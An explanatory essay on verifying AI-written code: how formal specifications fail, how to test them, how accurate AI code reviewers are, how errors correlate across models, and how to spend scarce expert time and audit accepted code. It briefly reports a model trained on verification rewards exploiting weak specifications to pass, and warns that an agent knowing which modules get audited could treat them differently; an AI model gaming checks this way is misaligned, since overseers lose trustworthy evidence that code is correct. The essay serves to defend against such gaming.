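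An engineer could allow exactly one answer for every balance by requiring $q = \lfloor (a+10)/20 \rfloor$, which rounds ties up. This looks like ordinary rounding, but if the account terms call for rounding ties to even, the specification is still wrong, and only someone who knows those terms would notice. Sign conventions in physics can cause the same problem, since a formula with the opposite sign may be just as precise.

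### How a specification can fail

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, define several of these faults exactly. Let $P(x)$ be the precondition on an input $x$, and $Q(x,y)$ the postcondition linking it to an output $y$. The acceptable outputs for $x$ are

$$A(x) = \{\,y : Q(x,y)\,\}.$$

A specification is strong if at least one input meets $P$ and every such input has exactly one acceptable output. It is weak if some input that meets $P$ has more than one acceptable output. If some input that meets $P$ has no acceptable output, no program can meet the specification. If no input meets $P$, the specification is vacuous and every program meets it.

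| Fault | Example for a sorting program | Check that needs no specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | The output is in order | Ask for a useless program that meets it, or plant faults in a correct one |
| Vacuous | The input is empty and has at least one element | Try the precondition on a real input |
| Contradictory | The output is in order and identical to the input | Try the postcondition on a known correct answer |
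| True of the wrong thing | The output is in decreasing order | Try known examples, or translate it into plain language |
| A case left open | Records with the same date can come out in any order | Search for an input with two acceptable outputs |

Weakness in this sense isn't always a fault. A network may have two equally short routes, and a route-finding program can return either. But someone should have decided that both are acceptable.

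### Trying the specification on known examples

The simplest check is to test the specification on inputs and outputs already known to be right or wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Agents read each problem and wrote a precondition and postcondition for Verus, the verifier for Rust. The researchers then tested each specification on valid and invalid inputs, and on correct and incorrect outputs. Many of the invalid and incorrect examples came from contestants who had tried to break one another's programs.

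For example, a program might have to find the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from zero, the answer is 1. A specification that requires only that the chosen position contain 20 accepts 1, but it also accepts 3. Testing the specification only on correct answers would never reveal this fault, because it accepts all of them.

The table shows the percentage of problems for which each agent's specification accepted every valid input and correct output, then the percentage for which it also rejected every invalid input and incorrect output:

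| Model | Accepted all good examples | Also rejected all bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6 | 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7 | 51.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1 | 25.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8 | 24.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8 | 21.5 |

Newer models are probably better at writing specifications, but a model that codes well can still get them wrong. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification, it solved 153 in Python.

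A bank can take correct examples from its transaction records and make incorrect ones by changing a recorded output, for instance by a cent. It can then confirm that the specification rejects the incorrect ones. Lahiri (2026) recommends this kind of test in *Intent Formalization* and notes that it works before anyone has written the program. The changes should resemble mistakes that people or models make. If the only authority is a running system, a team can record what that system does and grade the specification against the recordings. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) does this for production software.

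### Asking for a useless program

If a specification is weak, an agent that keeps trying until its proof passes may find a program that meets the specification without solving the intended problem. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a model for Dafny programs that passed verification, and its score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But the model was exploiting weak specifications in this way, so Tan had to filter out the vulnerable tasks.

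A team can look for loopholes in the specification first. Silva and colleagues' tool makes many small changes to a working program and keeps the altered versions that still pass verification against the unchanged specification. It then runs the original and the altered versions on the same inputs. If their outputs differ on any input, the specification is weak, and the team has a concrete example. Nobody has to judge the result, because the tool only compares outputs.

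One of their examples is a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 also passes verification. For a ladder whose single rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the real program returns 462.

A program that returns only default values, such as zero or an empty list, exposed about 69% of the weak specifications in a sample of 431. Twelve types of alteration together exposed 91.6% of the 2,841 weak specifications that the researchers had not used to choose the alterations. Finding a weak specification typically took 35 seconds. The programs solved contest problems, and code that changes a lot of shared data would be harder to test.

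People miss these loopholes too. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element of the output to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it strong, although an empty output always satisfies it. In *MutDafny* (2025), Amaral planted faults in 794 real-world Dafny programs and found five weak specifications by examining some of the faults that verification missed.

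### Looking for contradictions

People soon notice a contradictory postcondition, because no program passes. A contradictory precondition is more dangerous, because no input meets it and the verifier therefore accepts any program. This can happen when one clause requires an interest rate between 0 and 1, because its author writes 5% as 0.05, and another requires a rate of at least 2, because its author writes 2% as 2.

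Trying the precondition on a single real account would reveal the problem. A team can also ask the verifier to prove something false, such as $0=1$, from the same assumptions. If the verifier succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. They may still do so if it fails, because solvers don't find every proof. Silva and colleagues' tool includes this check, but a real input that meets the precondition is better evidence that the assumptions are consistent.

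Requirements that each look sensible alone can also conflict. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that translates a set of written requirements into logic and checks them together with a solver. The system can find a requirement that the others make redundant, or a condition that they rule out. Someone who knows the product then has to decide whether ruling it out was intentional.

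### Finding the cases nobody thought of

To find a case that the specification leaves open, a team can ask a solver to prove that two acceptable outputs for the same input must be equal:

$$P(x) \wedge Q(x,y) \wedge Q(x,y') \;\Rightarrow\; y=y'.$$

The proof fails for the bank's first rounding rule, and a solver could return $a=10$, $y=0$ and $y'=1$. The engineer can then ask the bank what interest it pays on 10 cents, which the bank can answer without knowing any logic. Silva and colleagues' tool proved, without help, that 88% of the strong specifications in their collection were strong. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used a similar check.

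The same idea works when the requirement is still in English. "Remove duplicates" could mean turning 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4 or into 1, 3, 4. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that has a model write several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and has the user choose the right output. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems.

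Neither method helps if the specification leaves out a subject entirely. Silva and colleagues describe such a gap in IronFleet, a verified system for keeping several computers in agreement. Its code made sure that a repeated request took effect only once, but its specification didn't require this. When other researchers switched off the protection, the system still passed verification. In a bank, such a gap could let a payment go through twice. Disabling each feature that users rely on, one at a time, and running verification again would expose the gap.

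Users' complaints can supply missing requirements. O'Reilly's *AI Code Review Only Catches Half of Your Bugs* describes an AI-assisted review of Gson, Google's library for reading and writing JSON. The review took requirements from users' reports, some dating back to 2016, and found that Gson accepted duplicate keys if the first one had an empty value. Years of tests and code reviews had missed the bug.

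### Translating the specification back into plain language

A bank's product manager may know the rounding rule but be unable to read a specification written in Dafny. A model can translate the specification into English. That model shouldn't be given the original request, or it may describe what the specification was supposed to require rather than what it does require.

Amster and colleagues automated the comparison. One model translates the specification into plain language without access to the request. A second model then compares that translation with the request, without access to the specification. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the specification called for removing the last, and the translation made the difference obvious.

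The test covered 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four languages. In the Dafny part, which came from 62 textbook programs, every faulty specification passed verification. The method flagged 94.5% of the faulty pairs and wrongly flagged about 8% of the sound ones. Its average accuracy across the two groups was 93.1%, compared with 84.0% for a single model that saw both texts without further guidance. Part of that improvement came from a list of harmless rewrites and common errors, since the single model scored 88.9% when given the same list.

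In a related test, separating the two steps gave almost no advantage when the strongest model was the judge, so it may matter less as models improve. The faults were also deliberate changes to textbook programs and competition problems, and a wrong business rule may be harder to spot. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) cautions that translating a text into formal language and back is not always a reliable test of the first translation.

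Asking a model whether its own specification is right is an even weaker check. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge 191 of its own specifications that tests on known examples had shown to be faulty, and it approved 49 of them (26%).

### How often models write the wrong specification

Engineers use TLA+ to specify systems of communicating computers, but models have only a few hundred public modules to learn it from, according to *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026). Even a model that knows the language may write a specification that is too weak. Silva and colleagues examined 359 specifications that VeriEquivBench labels strong, all from single-method files, and proved 252 (70%) weak. They included only programs that Dafny could verify, and weak specifications are easier to verify, so the share of weak ones among all model-written specifications may be lower.

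Human approval doesn't guarantee that a specification is right either. People had labelled 185 specifications in an older collection as strong, but 19 of them were weak. Zeng and colleagues cite an analysis that found 10% of the expert-written specifications in that collection were wrong, and in their own review they found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

A low score can also reflect the difficulty of the test. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing Rocq specifications for 164 short programs. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% and the worst on 1%. To pass, a model had to prove that its specification accepted each correct example. When the specifications were written by experts instead, the best model completed the proofs for only 30%. The 28% therefore mostly reflects how hard the proofs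 were.

A team without reviewers is most at risk when a model is given faulty code before it writes the specification. If the code drops fractions of a cent, the model may write a specification that requires dropping them. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that people had written for contests. Three models received each program with its written requirement and were not told whether the program was correct. For the incorrect programs, only about a quarter of attempts produced a specification that the researchers' tests classed as faithful. Many of GPT-5.5's specifications were too complex to classify, so its true share of faithful specifications may be higher.

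A faulty program passed verification less often. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 33 of the 903 incorrect programs passed, and in 27 of those cases the specification had copied the program's mistake. Only 126 of the 500 correct programs passed. If a model's programs were right 90% of the time and these rates held, the share of verified programs that were wrong would be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 33/903}{0.1 \times 33/903 + 0.9 \times 126/500} \approx 1.6\%.$$

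That is much better than 10%, but the team would have to do without a proof for three quarters of its correct programs.

Hiding the code from the model prevents copying, but fewer correct programs then pass verification. Across the three models, the share that passed fell from 18.5% to 9.3% when the model saw only the requirement and the function's opening line, partly because loop invariants depend on the code. Asking the model to consider the requirement before looking at the code made almost no difference to the number of faithful specifications for incorrect programs, but in that experiment the model could still revise its answer after seeing the code. A stricter arrangement would have one model write the precondition and postcondition from the requirement, lock them, and let another model add only the invariants.

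### Whether a specification is easier to review than the code

Supporters of formal verification argue that people can review a short specification instead of a long program. mmapped.blog's *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock* describes a machine-checkable specification as a summary that readers can trust enough to skip the implementation. Kleppmann acknowledges that writing specifications takes expertise, but thinks it is far quicker than writing proofs by hand. Now that agents write the proofs, it is more useful to compare the time spent writing a specification with the time spent reading the code.

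Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) disputes that specification documents are simpler than the code they describe. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a line of specification probably takes considerably more thought than a line of code. Both argue from experience rather than from measurements of review time, and whether a specification is simpler than its code depends on the program.

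For GPU kernels, the supporters are right. The specification of matrix multiplication fits on one line,

$$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}B_{kj},$$

while the kernel in LARK's example takes about 300. Anyone who knows basic linear algebra can check the formula, whatever chip the kernel runs on. The same goes for sorting, for file formats and cryptography with published standards, and for the requirement that a program never crash. New business rules can also suit this approach if a contract already sets them out. But *The Specification Spectrum* notes that verified code still has to work with unverified databases and file readers. A proof about the interest formula doesn't help if the program reads the wrong balance.

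For an old COBOL system, the sceptics are mostly right. Its exceptions may be recorded only in the code, so a complete specification could be almost as long as the program. If a model derives the specification from the code, the specification will include the code's mistakes, as many of GPT-5.5's did when faulty programs passed. A proof against such a specification can show only that a Java translation behaves like the original. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) recounts a 1979 argument that software developed step by step never has a specification independent of the code. Aktagon finds this weak, because people can decide whether to change the code or the specification when they conflict. At a bank whose programmers have retired, perhaps nobody can make that decision with confidence, so the bank may do better to specify a few important rules and check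 the rest of the translation's behaviour against the old program.

The sceptics are also right about exploratory science, where researchers revise the equations as they learn and may not know what result to expect. A specification of the whole simulator would mainly restate the current model, but some parts can still have short, stable specifications. A laboratory could specify and verify its unit conversions, its file reader and the routine that divides the grid among processors, then keep its specialists' time for the equations.

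## Dividing the checking between AI reviewers and the few experts

The experts who can settle questions about a rounding rule or a sign convention have little time, and agents produce far more code than these experts could read. A model can read all of it, but whether it can stand in for an expert depends on how often it accepts faulty code and how often it rejects sound code.

Suppose agents have written 1,000 modules, of which 100 are faulty. An AI reviewer that catches 90% of the faulty modules and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones will flag 135 modules, 90 faulty and 45 sound. An expert then examines 135 modules instead of 1,000. The other 865 are accepted without expert review, and 10 of them are faulty.

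### How accurate AI reviewers are

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues studied models trained to criticise code. Longer critiques could also invent more defects or dwell on trivial ones, as Farrag (2026) notes in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*

False alarms are still the main weakness in Verilog, which has far less public code than Python. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, gave 12 models 114 pairs of Verilog modules. Each pair had one sound and one faulty module for the same specification, and simulation had confirmed which was which. The models saw one module at a time and had no tools. This table applies six of the results to 1,000 modules, of which 100 are faulty:

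| Reviewer | Faulty modules accepted | Sound modules rejected | Modules flagged in 1,000 | Flagged but sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 113 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 147 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 219 | 119 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 357 | 260 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 445 | 371 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 627 | 529 |

Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. They differed mainly in how much sound code they rejected. With GPT-4.1, an expert would have to look at 627 modules, 529 of which would be sound. Some rejections came from misapplied Verilog rules, such as those on the width of numbers. Others came from requirements that weren't in the specification, such as a particular style of reset.

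Mahmud normally asked for a verdict followed by a reason. When GPT-4.1 had to trace the logic before giving its verdict, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Asking for the same tracing after the verdict didn't help, because the models rarely changed an answer they had already given. For example, Gemma 4 once accepted a module and then wrote in its explanation that the module was buggy.

Farrag tested six models on Python and Java and found fewer false alarms. Only one of the models, Claude Haiku 5.5, was also in Mahmud's study. When the models reviewed short programs and gave only a verdict, they rejected 3.7% of the sound programs and accepted 1.0% of the faulty ones. When they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix, they rejected 5.9% and accepted 0.8%. The second approach raises more false alarms but gives developers a fix to try, and 93.1% of the fixes for faulty programs passed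 the tests. Some edits to sound programs broke them, so a proposed fix needs testing like any other change.

Farrag repeated a study by Jin and Chen in which models asked for an explanation and a fix had rejected about 61% of the sound programs. Part of the difference between the two studies' results came from errors in the benchmark. For one of its three collections, the released checking code never ran the tests. Farrag also found faults in 79 programs that had passed a first audit but that AI reviewers had then rejected, so rejections that had looked like false alarms were correct. A team that measures a reviewer's accuracy should therefore recheck each supposedly sound module that the reviewer rejects.

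Both studies used small programs. Mahmud's modules were 6 to 134 lines long, and most came from a public benchmark whose answers may be in the models' training data. Reviewing changes to real projects is harder. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested seven models on this task in five popular languages. The models found 34–63% of the known problems, and only 46–63% of their comments were valid. These models are about a year old, and current ones may do better.

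None of these results covers COBOL, Fortran or a company's private language, so a team that uses one should run its own test of the AI reviewer, using modules from its history of bug fixes. A module is faulty just before a fix and probably sound just after it. Real faults are better test material than planted ones, which can be too easy to find. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both kinds, the 12 models missed the real fault in 28 of 504 cases and the planted one in 9 of 504. A planted fault may stand out because it changes a single symbol, whereas a model's own mistake is in code that all looks plausible.

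### Rules that the reviewer doesn't know either

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI reviewers handle specialist research papers. For the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Human reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the rest.

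Reading code was one of the agents' strengths. About three quarters of the papers came with source code, and 28 of the scientists' comments praised an agent for inspecting it. In several inspections, the agent found bugs or found that the code used a different method from the one in the paper. One scientist was impressed, since human reviewers seldom inspect code because "it would consume a substantial amount of time".

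The scientists judged 82–86% of the agents' criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the weakest. But the agents' correct criticisms were more often important. On a measure combining correctness, importance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60% and the best human reviewer 48%.

The most common complaint about the agents, in 54 comments, was that they lacked knowledge of a field's norms. One agent criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details of its simulation and fitting that researchers at CERN normally keep internal. Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and 37 described an agent reporting something as missing when it was in the paper.

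In these examples, an agent that lacked specialist knowledge raised a false alarm, which an expert can dismiss. In code review, the same lack of knowledge can let a fault through, because a reviewer needs to know a rule to notice that the code breaks it. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted one bug in each of five short Python functions and had four AI reviewers review each function five times without a specification. One function broke a medical coding rule that the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis. All four reviewers missed the bug every time. Another function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. Claude presented the swapped figures as the official rule in all five of its reviews, while Gemini found the mistake in all five of its own.

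These experiments are tiny, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test this idea. In an earlier round, the descriptions in the code accidentally stated each rule, so the reviewer could compare the code with the description. Zietsman had to remove the rules to find out what the model knew unaided. A team can deliberately do the opposite and have its expert write each rule beside the code. A reviewer has no other way to know rules such as a bank's unpublished policies.

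### When a second reviewer helps

In the example of 1,000 modules, the first reviewer let 10 faulty ones through. A second reviewer of the same skill whose mistakes are independent would catch 9 of them and leave 1. If it tends to overlook the same faults and misses 8 of the 10, it leaves 8. With $F$ faulty modules, a first reviewer that misses a share $m$ of them, and a second that misses a share $s$ of what the first missed, the number left is

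$$F\,m\,s.$$

Here $F = 100$ and $m = 0.1$, so the result depends only on $s$. The second reviewer may also wrongly flag 5% of the 855 sound modules that the first accepted, or about 43. If its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, the expert examines 52 more modules and finds 9 faults among them. If $s = 0.8$, the expert examines 45 more and finds 2.

Running the same model on the same code again adds almost nothing, because a model that gets a Verilog rule wrong tends to repeat the mistake. Mahmud ran each of three models five times and used each model's majority verdict. All five answers agreed on 93–94% of the modules, and accuracy did not improve.

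Reviewers can also share mistakes with the author of the code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming-contest problems in Python, then had each review both sets of programs. The reviewer couldn't run anything and had to return a final program:

| Author | Reviewer | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
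|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |

Claude failed only 9% of the problems on its first attempt, but when it reviewed those failures, it left 7 of 10 unrepaired. GPT-5.5 repaired no more of them, so Claude's own blind spots can't be the whole explanation, and the problems were probably hard for both models. Claude repaired slightly more of GPT-5.5's failures than GPT-5.5 itself did. The reviewer's skill seems to matter at least as much as its independence, and a less skilled reviewer can make code worse. GPT-5.5's reviews cut the share of Claude's programs that passed from 91.4% to 82.8%. A team can avoid this by letting the reviewer report problems but not rewrite the code.

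Using better models may not make AI reviewers' mistakes more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate pairs agreed more often when both were wrong. The questions were not about code and the models are now old, but AI reviewers also overlapped in the study of *Nature*-family papers, where about 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers.

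Efforts to make models differ have had modest effects. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models write specifications in two deliberately different languages. When both specifications were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 22% of the time, compared with 25% when both were in one language. On another benchmark, the figure fell from 10% to 6%. Failing on different tests doesn't prove that programs have independent faults. Nogueira and colleagues inspected faulty programs by hand and found that those failing on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

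A second check is more likely to catch the remaining 10 modules if it uses different evidence. For example, the old program's output, a simulation, or an expert's rule can reveal a mistake that every model makes when reading the code.

### Where an hour of expert time does the most good

An expert's time should go first to the modules where it is likely to prevent the most harm. Suppose that after all the other checks, a module still has a chance $r$ of being faulty, and that a fault would cost $L$. If an expert spends $t$ hours on the module and would find a fault with probability $d$, each hour saves on average

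$$\frac{r\,d\,L}{t}.$$

These invented figures for a bank use $d = 0.8$:

| Module | Other checks | $r$ | $L$ | $t$ | Saved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest calculation | Tests that rarely reach rounding boundaries | 5% | $1,000,000 | 20 | $2,000 |
| Payment-file reader | Comparison with the old program, and a proof that it can't crash | 1% | $500,000 | 10 | $400 |
| Layout of printed statements | None | 20% | $5,000 | 4 | $200 |

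The statement layout is the most likely to be wrong, but it comes last because a mistake there does little harm. Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but sorting modules into low, medium and high, once for harm and once for the strength of the other checks, will often give the same order. Averages should not decide the order where a fault could cause irreversible harm, such as injuring the operator of a machine. An expert should examine that code however small $r$ appears to be.

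An expert can examine a module without reading it line by line. The engineers in Mistral's Fortran project chose which intermediate values to compare, and an expert can also supply a relation that should hold between two runs, a sign convention or a short specification. The team can apply a written rule to every later version of the code and give it to AI reviewers, whereas an expert who reads 500 lines has checked only one version of them.

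Flagged modules need sorting before they reach the expert, since 45 of the 135 in the example are sound. An agent can first try to reproduce each claimed fault, as with the CUDA programs in *Omokage*. Mahmud similarly suggests settling disagreements between models by simulation. A module that breaks a stated requirement on a permitted input can go straight back for repair. The expert then deals mostly with questions that running the code can't settle, such as whether the stated requirement is right. A module may still be faulty even if the agent finds no failing input, so the expert should also check those modules where a fault would be more dangerous.

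### Auditing a sample of accepted code

So far nobody has looked at the 865 accepted modules. The team can estimate how many are faulty by having an expert examine a random sample. If all 60 modules in a sample are sound, the fault rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence, by the $3/n$ bound.

The true rate in the example is 1.2%, and a sample of 60 has only about an even chance of including a faulty module. A clean sample is good evidence that the checks haven't failed badly, but it can't distinguish a rate of 1% from zero. Lowering the limit to 1% takes a sample of about 300 modules with no faults. If the expert finds one fault among the 60, the limit rises to just under 8%. The cause of the fault matters more than the new limit, because the same mistake may be in modules outside the sample.

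This calculation assumes that the expert notices every fault in the modules sampled. If the expert notices only a share $d$ of them, the limit becomes roughly

$$\frac{3}{nd}.$$

With $n = 60$ and $d = 0.8$, it is about 6%. The team can estimate $d$ by mixing in some modules with known faults, without telling the expert which they are. Estimating $d$ is especially worthwhile if the expert saves time by working out the right results for a few awkward inputs instead of reading the code, since that method will miss more faults.

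A computer should choose the sample only after the other checks are finished, because an agent with access to the list of modules an expert would examine could treat them differently. Dangerous modules need their own sample. If 50 of the 865 modules handle payments, a single sample of 60 would include only three or four of them, so it might be better to examine all 50.

### Rules for accepting code

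Before any code arrives, the team should decide what evidence each class of module needs. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, proposes a six-level scale for scientific results called the PROOF Ladder. Each level adds to the ones below it:

| Level | What researchers must provide |
|---|---|
| 1. Self-consistent | Code and data under version control, with tests that ideally cover at least 95% of the code |
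| 2. Published | Public data, and a statement of how they used and controlled the AI |
| 3. Reproducible | Instructions that recreate the results, ideally byte for byte, and that the researchers have followed themselves |
| 4. Traceable | A public history from the raw data to the figures, including prompts and changes made by hand |
| 5. Regenerated | A new version of the analysis, made with a different agent, whose results fall within ranges stated in the publication |
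| 6. Attested | Public confirmation by independent people that they have regenerated the results too |

A laboratory could require level 3 for a figure in an internal report and level 5 for a result used to make an expensive decision. Neither level would show that the result is correct, because Barnes intends the scale to measure how well researchers controlled the AI. Level 5 is the first to call for a second agent, but agents' mistakes are correlated, and Barnes warns that even at level 6, different agents may have introduced identical bugs. The laboratory would still need a check from outside the code, such as testing whether a quantity is conserved or comparing the result with a measurement.

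Companies need rules about putting code into service as well. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* warns that agents can finish such a project in months but that managing the change still sets the pace. It advises companies to define a target, a certificate and a promotion policy. For its interest program, a bank might choose these:

- **Target:** Java that matches the COBOL to the cent, including its known bugs.
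- **Certificate:** a file containing the comparison results, the share of planted faults that the tests detected, the expert's rulings on disagreements, and a list of what nobody checked.
- **Promotion policy:** the Java runs beside the COBOL through a month-end and a year-end before it replaces it, and a named person approves the switch.

Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* recommends starting with one moderately complex component that has clear boundaries, and testing at each step. It leaves decisions that require business knowledge to the company's engineers. Anthropic sells the agents for this work, so this is a vendor's advice rather than evidence that the method succeeds. Still, starting small lets a bank measure its reviewer's error rates before relying on that reviewer for anything important.

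An approval also has to identify exactly what someone approved. Barnes describes an analysis in which the eighth step uses data from the second. If an agent changes the script for the second step after a person has verified it, the final result is out of date without anyone knowing. To prevent this, the record for each module should include the version of every file it depends on, the models that wrote and reviewed it, the specification and tolerance, and the name of anyone who made a judgement. If any of those files changes, the approval lapses until someone repeats the checks.

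### Training the next experts

Relying on substitutes for experts could reduce the number of people who become experts, an effect that studies of reviewer accuracy don't measure. People become experts partly by writing ordinary code and having a colleague correct it. If agents write the code and models review it, a bank may never train a replacement for its last COBOL programmer. The expert-written rules that the other checks depend on would then go out of date, with nobody able to revise them.

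A developer can already produce working software in a language without learning it. Barnes built vaibify, a program for managing AI-assisted research, entirely with agents, and its interface is in JavaScript, which Barnes doesn't know. This took thousands of prompts, with tens of thousands of tests to keep the agents on course.

Not knowing JavaScript may do little harm, because many other people know it. People who know what an old simulator is supposed to compute are harder to replace, and newcomers are unlikely to learn this by approving an agent's work.

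Avoiding AI wouldn't solve the problem either. Banks ran short of COBOL programmers long before agents could write COBOL, because few young people wanted to learn it. The practical question is whether the remaining experts spend some of their time teaching.

The audit is a good place to train a newcomer, who can examine the same 60 modules as the expert, write down a verdict on each before seeing anyone else's, and then go through the differences with the expert. Disagreements between the old and new programs are also useful exercises, once the team has narrowed each one to a single account or grid cell. Training slows the audit, perhaps by half, but the team can use the modules with known faults to measure the newcomer's progress. When the newcomer finds about as many of those faults as the expert does, the bank has a second person who can judge the code.
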